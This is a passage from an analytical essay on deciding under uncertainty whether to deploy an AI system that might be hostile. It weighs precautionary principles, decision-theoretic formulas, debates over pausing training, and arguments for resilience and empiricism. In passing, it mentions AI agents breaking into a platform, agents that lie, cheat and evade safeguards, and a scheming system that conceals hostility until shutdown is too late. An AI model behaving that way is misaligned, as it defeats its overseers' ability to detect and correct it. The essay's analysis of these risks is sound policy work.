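Competition raises a different problem, because companies may lose little if they all wait, but a company that waits alone may lose a lot. Suppose that whoever deploys first gains 20, that deployment by anyone has a 0.30 chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 90, and that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Deploying first is worth 20 − 27 = −7 to the developer, and waiting is worth −27. If each company would lose 900 instead, the figures are −250 and −270. The developer should deploy first in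 both cases, because it bears the expected loss from a catastrophe whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) derives this result in a fuller model and calls the cases where companies deploy at a loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead anyway and is equally dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets countries respond to each other, and finds that a front-runner will pause if it expects to win and fears catastrophe enough. Tan's remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize, would change the payoffs without requiring anyone to become more certain about what AI systems want.

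### Versions of the precautionary principle

These dangers of delay underlie the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown it to be safe, forbids every option. The developer could not deploy the system because it might be hostile, and she could not delay it because patients might die or a careless rival might get ahead. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to guide decisions only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

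A weak version avoids this by claiming only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off precautions. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies this version to artificial general intelligence but calls it the strongest formulation. It then treats the principle as placing the burden of proof on developers, who must show that the risks are manageable. That goes well beyond the weak version, which doesn't assign a burden of proof.

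The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a middle position in 2006, arguing that maximin is reasonable under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the other options have outcomes they can't accept, and the threats are realistic. The developer doesn't meet all of these conditions when delay is an option, since people may care a great deal about the benefits they would lose by delaying. She comes closer if her only options are full and limited deployment. The extra 4 from full deployment may matter little beside a loss of 90, and maximin then favours limited deployment.

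*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture what we ordinarily mean by precaution. It instead proposes a handful of practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. That may well be right about what the word ordinarily means, but a developer can still ask whether Gardiner's conditions hold for her decision.

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, which has two requirements. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the precautionary principle can't both recommend it and forbid it. It should also be efficient, meaning that we prefer the consistent precaution that sacrifices less. A developer who acts on bare possibilities can't satisfy consistency, because delay could also end in catastrophe. If she acts only on threats supported by direct evidence, such as misconduct in tests,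 she has a reason to reject full deployment, but she must apply the same standard to the evidence about rivals. Limited deployment does well on both requirements, since it reduces the danger from the system and gives up less of the benefit than delay.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of these versions concern threats that somebody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* adds a residual state, *r*, for everything missing from the list. Nobody knows what the options are worth in that state, but we might be able to set limits on how much better one would be than another. Let *e* be the option that looks better on the known possibilities and *f* the safe option. In the residual state, *f* is better than *e* by at least *δ*_L and at most *δ*_U. The degree of membership *μ* measures how seriously we take each state, and *w* is an option's value in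 it. Someone who adds up weighted values should avoid *e* if

*μ*(*r*) · *δ*_L ≥ Σ *μ*(*s*) · [*w*(*e*, *s*) − *w*(*f*, *s*)]

where the sum covers all the known states *s*. In words, she should avoid the option that is open to unpleasant surprises if even the mildest surprise, weighted by how seriously she takes surprises, would cost at least as much as the option gains on the known possibilities.

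Someone who uses minimax regret looks at the worst surprise instead. As long as *δ*_L isn't negative, she should avoid *e* if

*μ*(*r*) · *δ*_U ≥ max over *s* of *μ*(*s*) · [*w*(*e*, *s*) − *w*(*f*, *s*)]

Suppose the developer is choosing between full and limited deployment and gives "benign" a weight of 0.96, "hostile" 0.04 and the residual state 0.05. (Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1.) Full deployment leads by 0.56 on the known states. If it would be worse than limited deployment by between 20 and 80 in the residual state, the first condition is met, because 0.05 × 20 = 1 is more than 0.56, so she should choose limited deployment. The second condition is also met, because 0.05 × 80 = 4 is more than 3.84, the largest weighted regret from choosing limited deployment.

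If a surprise could also be pleasant and favour full deployment by up to 10, the weighted sum no longer ranks the two options, but minimax regret still favours limited deployment. The condition therefore makes precise an assumption that advocates of precaution often leave vague. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose argument the paper formalises, wrote that an option is worse than its known risks indicate "if most surprises are unpleasant".

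There is some reason to believe this of full deployment, because people have few ways to recover from a surprise when a powerful system has little supervision. The reason is weaker when the choice is between delay and limited deployment, because rivals can also do things nobody expected. A developer who has no idea what the surprise might be will also struggle to defend a *δ*_L of 20 or a weight of 0.05.

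### What it would take to show safety

How demanding a burden of proof is depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a regulator permits full deployment once it is the best option at every credence in the developer's range. The developer's highest credence that the system is hostile then has to fall from 0.30 to below 0.047, which takes evidence about nine times as probable if the system is benign as if it is hostile. If the range went up to 0.90, the evidence would have to be about 185 times as probable. Passing a test that a hostile system could also recognise and pass would provide little of the evidence needed in either case.

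In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues further propose that the decision-maker show she understands the system in its setting, the argument for its safety, the decision, and why she framed the decision as she did. They worry that companies under time pressure, with AI writing many of the documents, could produce a persuasive safety case that nobody in charge understands. The decision-maker would be tested on whether she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and would record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

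The team tried the method on a hypothetical case in which a robotics company wants to use an AI coding agent that might be scheming. They found the method workable, and it led to changes in the design, but they haven't yet tried the tests with real decision-makers. The method accounts for ignorance without expressing it as a probability. A developer who can't tell what motivates her system would have to write that down and explain why deployment is acceptable anyway.

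Barrett and colleagues also used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a stress test, because the stakes are high and direct measurement is impossible. In that book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that in effect makes the burden of proof impossible to meet for now. Signatories would put advanced chips under international monitoring, with a suggested limit of eight of the best 2024 chips for anyone outside the monitoring. They would outlaw research that makes powerful AI easier to build, and would destroy a data centre if necessary to enforce the ban.

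A treaty that worked would solve the problem of rivals and make waiting much less harmful. But enforcing it could start a war, so a principle that forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe would forbid the treaty too. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need such a principle, because they are nearly certain that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A person whose credence lies between 0.02 and 0.30 can't simply adopt their conclusion. In the deployment example, limited deployment is better than delay throughout that range. She could reply that nobody can supervise a superintelligence, so a hostile one would cause a loss of 90 however carefully people deployed it. Delay would then be best at any credence above 0.10, and much of her case for the treaty would depend on supervision failing.

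### Six weeks of delay

Companies usually slow down after something has gone wrong. OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training, but describes its decision as proactive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up the model. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had milder incidents of the same kind as OpenAI's, but he said that the decision was not prompted by any incident or credible concern about one. In September, however, he had given the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons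 for slowing the whole industry.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. This is close to what the precautionary argument recommends, which is to set a standard in advance and work to meet it. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the standard. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

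The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two assessments are compatible, because Anthropic can lose roughly six weeks while postponing dangerous systems by only two or three days. The postponement is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

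Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make its successors more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that such a rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

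Two or three days would be almost useless for learning. Most of the delay's value, if it has much, must come from six weeks of work on security and alignment, some of which the company might have done without the delay. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, saying that companies need to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

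Amodei and Lifland also place the burden of proof differently. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so development continues by default. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous systems from being built until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. If the evidence about motivations stays as unclear as it is now, the next training run could begin under Amodei's rule but not under Lifland's.

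## The case that uncertainty gives no ground for alarm

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do while the evidence is unclear, but both think the danger is serious enough to justify slowing down. Other people think ignorance about the future is a poor reason to fear it. Some of them deny that the risk is high. Others say only that nobody can put a number on it that a government should act on, which even someone very worried could believe.

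### A future that nobody can foresee

The economist Tyler Cowen denies that the risk is high, because he thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he observes that people at the start of the printing-press or fossil-fuel era had little idea what would follow. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions and also spread the writings of Hitler and Lenin, but he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. His attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

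Cowen also explains why careful people might become too pessimistic. He says it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society holds together, so the future looks worse the longer someone reasons about it from scratch. He also denies that anyone can choose to keep things as they are. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people may as well get something in return. He says American society grew up decentralised so that it could take such risks. He supports work on alignment and has funded some, but in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom to guard against a risk that is far from certain.

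Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. In his example, astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. Somebody who lists 100 possibilities, one of which is that the aliens kill everybody, could put the danger at 1% and then lower it by listing more. The developer did the same when she divided benign systems into twenty-one kinds.

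Perhaps Cowen means that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so we should start from a very low probability. Alexander answers that this probability depends on what we compare AI to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began has killed humanity, which suggests a probability near 0%. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one and, by his account, wiped it out, which suggests a probability near 100%.

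Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This splits the possibilities into two equal parts, yet he objects when Cowen seems to split the future into a hundred equal parts. However, Alexander doesn't apply his rule to AI. He estimates a 33% chance of extinction, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length, and he asks Cowen for a figure and an argument of the same kind.

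One reader of the exchange pointed out that real agnosticism should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Suppose an optimist's credence that the developer's system is hostile is 0.001 and a pessimist's is 0.70. Each decides there is an even chance that their way of thinking about AI is wrong, in which case they would fall back on 0.10. The optimist rises to about 0.05 and the pessimist falls to 0.40. The optimist had favoured full deployment and the pessimist delay, but both now favour limited deployment. An optimist whose fallback was also 0.001 wouldn't move, but would have to explain why someone without a trustworthy model of AI should be so confident.

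### One story or many

Doom may not be improbable even if every story of it is, because many different stories can end in doom. Suppose the developer could list 100 equally likely accounts of what her system wants. If one describes hostile motives, *p* is 0.01 and she should deploy fully. If five do, *p* is 0.05 and limited deployment is slightly better than full deployment (5.3 versus 5), even though each account still has a probability of only 0.01.

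Mowshowitz, in a reply to Cowen, claims that doom is a large class of this kind. He thinks most outcomes are terrible for people once something more intelligent than them is steering events, and that this holds even if we reject most of the details of any particular story. We can even make survival look like the special case, as in the model that Cappelen and colleagues use, where humanity survives only if at least one of four layers of protection holds.

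Nobody has a list of equally likely accounts, and Mowshowitz's claim needs support from something like the counting argument or instrumental convergence. Both of those need further assumptions about training to show that catastrophe is probable. So neither Cowen's appeal to the number of possible futures nor his critics' claim that doom is the default establishes whether catastrophe is likely.

The time horizon of a prediction also matters. Another reader of the exchange remarked that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power. Predicting that an AI system will evade its overseers soon after its release is more like judging the reactor than foreseeing the effects of the printing press. The prediction may still be wrong, but Cowen's historical examples don't show that it is.

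Cowen's point about keeping things as they are is harder to dismiss. If a careless rival may go first, the developer can't treat delay as a safe option worth exactly 0. But Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he thinks it could prolong American hegemony and help with other existential risks. These are predictions about the effects of a radical new technology, which he says nobody is good at making. Without them, his agnosticism would give us no more reason to go ahead than to hold back.

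### Probabilities that governments should not use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that none of the usual ways of justifying a probability works for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to people estimating that probability or to companies using the estimates.

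Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have suggested estimating the risk of extinction from AI by comparison with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, but there is no theory of AI comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide.

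The remaining basis for an estimate is forecasters' own judgement, and forecasters disagree. In a 2022 tournament, they spent months trying to persuade one another, yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts. A better track record may not show whom to trust, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would not reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

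These figures are so high largely because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore hard to detect, but it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point about records seems stronger. Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another, which is why we wouldn't believe someone with an excellent record of predicting elections if he announced that aliens would land within a year.

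They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. That would be a reason to think the risk is lower, and they do consider the worried view alarmist. But their main argument is only about what an estimate can justify, so it would apply equally to a very low estimate used to defend a policy.

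### Doing nothing also needs a reason

A government that permits full deployment in the example is acting as if *p* were below 0.047, whether or not it has an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk, though they don't recommend doing nothing. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions would raise it.

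Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepts this but asks that the policies also do good if the risk is high. Neither limited nor full deployment passes both tests. Limited deployment does 4 worse than full deployment if the system is benign and 82 better if it is hostile.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom, while the precautionary argument puts it on the developer. They have a good case when a restriction is burdensome and rests only on a guess. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so a concern for liberty doesn't always favour the company. And a regulator can often explain a decision without a number, by giving a reason the public can understand and check, such as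 "This model attacked real people's software during a test."

Governments already require estimates for some risks with little precedent. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could show who would bear the losses and how large they might be. It would not make it easier to justify a probability of human extinction, because no one would survive to make an insurance claim.

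Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a difficulty that better forecasts alone wouldn't solve. To judge a policy, we need to know how much it would change the risk. For asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody acts and how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no clear equivalent of "if nobody acts", because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them. So two people who both put the risk at 5% may still disagree completely about a particular law.

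### Forecasters who expected too little

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust any estimates of extinction risk, we should prefer those of forecasting experts, which are lower. Recent events count against deferring much to those experts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that the best general forecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

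Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The errors were smaller over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%, although the forecast for one test of hacking ability was 20 points too low.

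None of the forecasts that Todd scored was about motivations. A system that excels at mathematics might be benign or hostile, and unless hostile systems are more likely than benign ones to be good at mathematics, its score is not evidence of hostility (the likelihood ratio is 1). Correctly predicting fast progress on benchmarks also doesn't establish any high estimates of extinction risk that the same forecasters may have, just as a good record on elections wouldn't make us trust a forecaster about aliens.

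Mistakes about capability affect the decision in other ways. A more capable hostile system can do more damage, so the developer should reject full deployment at a lower credence that the system is hostile. Faster progress also leaves less time to study each system before its successor arrives. So Todd's results can strengthen the case for caution without changing *p*.

### Resilience

Some measures help whatever the odds turn out to be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also say that reducing uncertainty should be a leading aim of policy. A hospital that can work on paper when its computers fail is more resilient, whether the cause is a hostile AI system, a criminal or a flood. Austin ML Journal Club's summary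 of the approach, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds protection for democratic institutions and the technical and policy skills that good defences require.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available, so they don't think making models safe or trying to stop their spread will be enough. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) have a similar aim in their guide, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* They write that governments can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late. They recommend reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt as people learn more.

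Suppose such measures halve the loss from a hostile system, to 45 under full deployment and 4 under limited deployment, and pay for themselves by preventing ordinary crime and accidents. They are then worth having at any *p* above zero, so people who disagree about AI can all support them. They don't settle whether to release the system, because the credence at which full deployment stops being the best option rises from 0.047 to about 0.089, still within the developer's range of 0.02 to 0.30. But they reduce the loss from a wrong choice. If the right credence is 0.30, choosing full deployment gives up 9.5 instead of 21.8.

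Resilience does little against a catastrophe that nobody survives, or against a system able to disable the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor can rely heavily on resilience because they expect people to remain in control and regard superintelligence, as usually described, as an incoherent idea. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of this, and objects to setting some risks aside as speculative or not immediate enough to prepare for. Even against human attackers, defences may come too slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* acknowledges that an attacker can use a new capability without the long process that organisations such as hospitals must go through to adopt AI.

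### Arguments without data

Another objection comes from empiricists about AI risk, who think that a long theoretical argument for catastrophe deserves little weight until observations support it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes a similar position, recommending that we dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence and attend to harms we can already see. Cowen is blunter, complaining of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories".

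Arithmetic supports some of this suspicion. If each of nine steps has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all nine are true is 0.39. At 0.8 per step it is 0.13, and at 0.5 it is about 0.002. Plausible reasoning about neural networks has also failed before, as the overfitting parody shows.

But 0.13 is well above 0.047, the probability at which the developer should give up full deployment. The conclusion could also be true for a reason outside the argument, so the product is only a lower limit on its probability. Empiricism therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. An empiricist who believes the risk is low must start from a low credence, and any theoretical argument for starting there deserves the same suspicion.

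The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested a way for the two sides to talk to each other. He contrasts people who report the probability their own model of the future implies with people who follow what he calls "Knightian norms", after Frank Knight. The second group thinks the hardest part of an unfamiliar domain is often knowing which questions to ask, so a confident number sounds to them like a claim to superhuman foresight. If someone announces a 90% chance of doom, they will argue about whether anyone could know that. Ngo suggests the speaker instead say that, after long thought, she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Listeners might translate this into 10%, 50% or 90%, but they can all ask about the ways she has considered.

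This is good advice for a conversation, and Ngo thinks the remaining disagreement often doesn't change what people should do. A commenter replied that the disagreement with Cowen really is about how to reason under uncertainty. That disagreement can also affect decisions. Ngo says that somebody who believes in very strong Knightian uncertainty would prepare more for the unexpected, which is close to the argument for resilience. A developer chooses limited deployment on hearing 10% and delay on hearing 90%.

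Another participant asked people who say that AI is unpredictable to argue for that claim as carefully as they want others to argue for doom. For instance, one can show that nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, and explain exactly why. The player can still keep the ball in play by watching it and hitting it at the right moments. People disagree about whether they could correct a powerful AI system in the same way.

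### When the data come too late

Empiricism works badly when the harm comes before the evidence. Alexander recalls doctors who found no study of whether the new coronavirus could pass between people, told the public there was no evidence that it could, and opposed precautions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* compares early language models to the sea drawing back before a tsunami. People who wait for the wave itself as evidence have very little time to act. But people know what the receding sea means from earlier tsunamis, and no AI system has taken over before.

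In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sides with the empiricists more than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus existed. Cotra would still keep strict standards for policy, even though she thinks they have a serious chance of getting everyone killed in the case of AI, because she thinks loosening them is more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation.

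Cotra's example of the problem is an experiment on how much AI helps programmers. METR found that tools from early 2025 made experienced developers slightly slower. When it tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, the method no longer worked, because participants didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI and either dropped out or changed what they worked on. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus in time, since AI agents have already lied, cheated and evaded safeguards in thousands of public examples, and much remains to be tested.

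We can work out how much an empiricist policy depends on timely evidence. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.10 that her system is hostile, deploys it fully, and plans to shut it down at the first clear sign of hostility. If the sign comes in time, she loses 8, and otherwise she loses 90. With *w* as the probability that a hostile system gives such a sign in time, her plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × [8*w* + 90(1 − *w*)] = 8.2*w*

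Limited deployment is worth 4.6, so her plan is better only if *w* exceeds about 0.56. For a reckless system like Mythos 5, *w* may well be that high, but a competent schemer would try to give no sign until it was too late to stop it.
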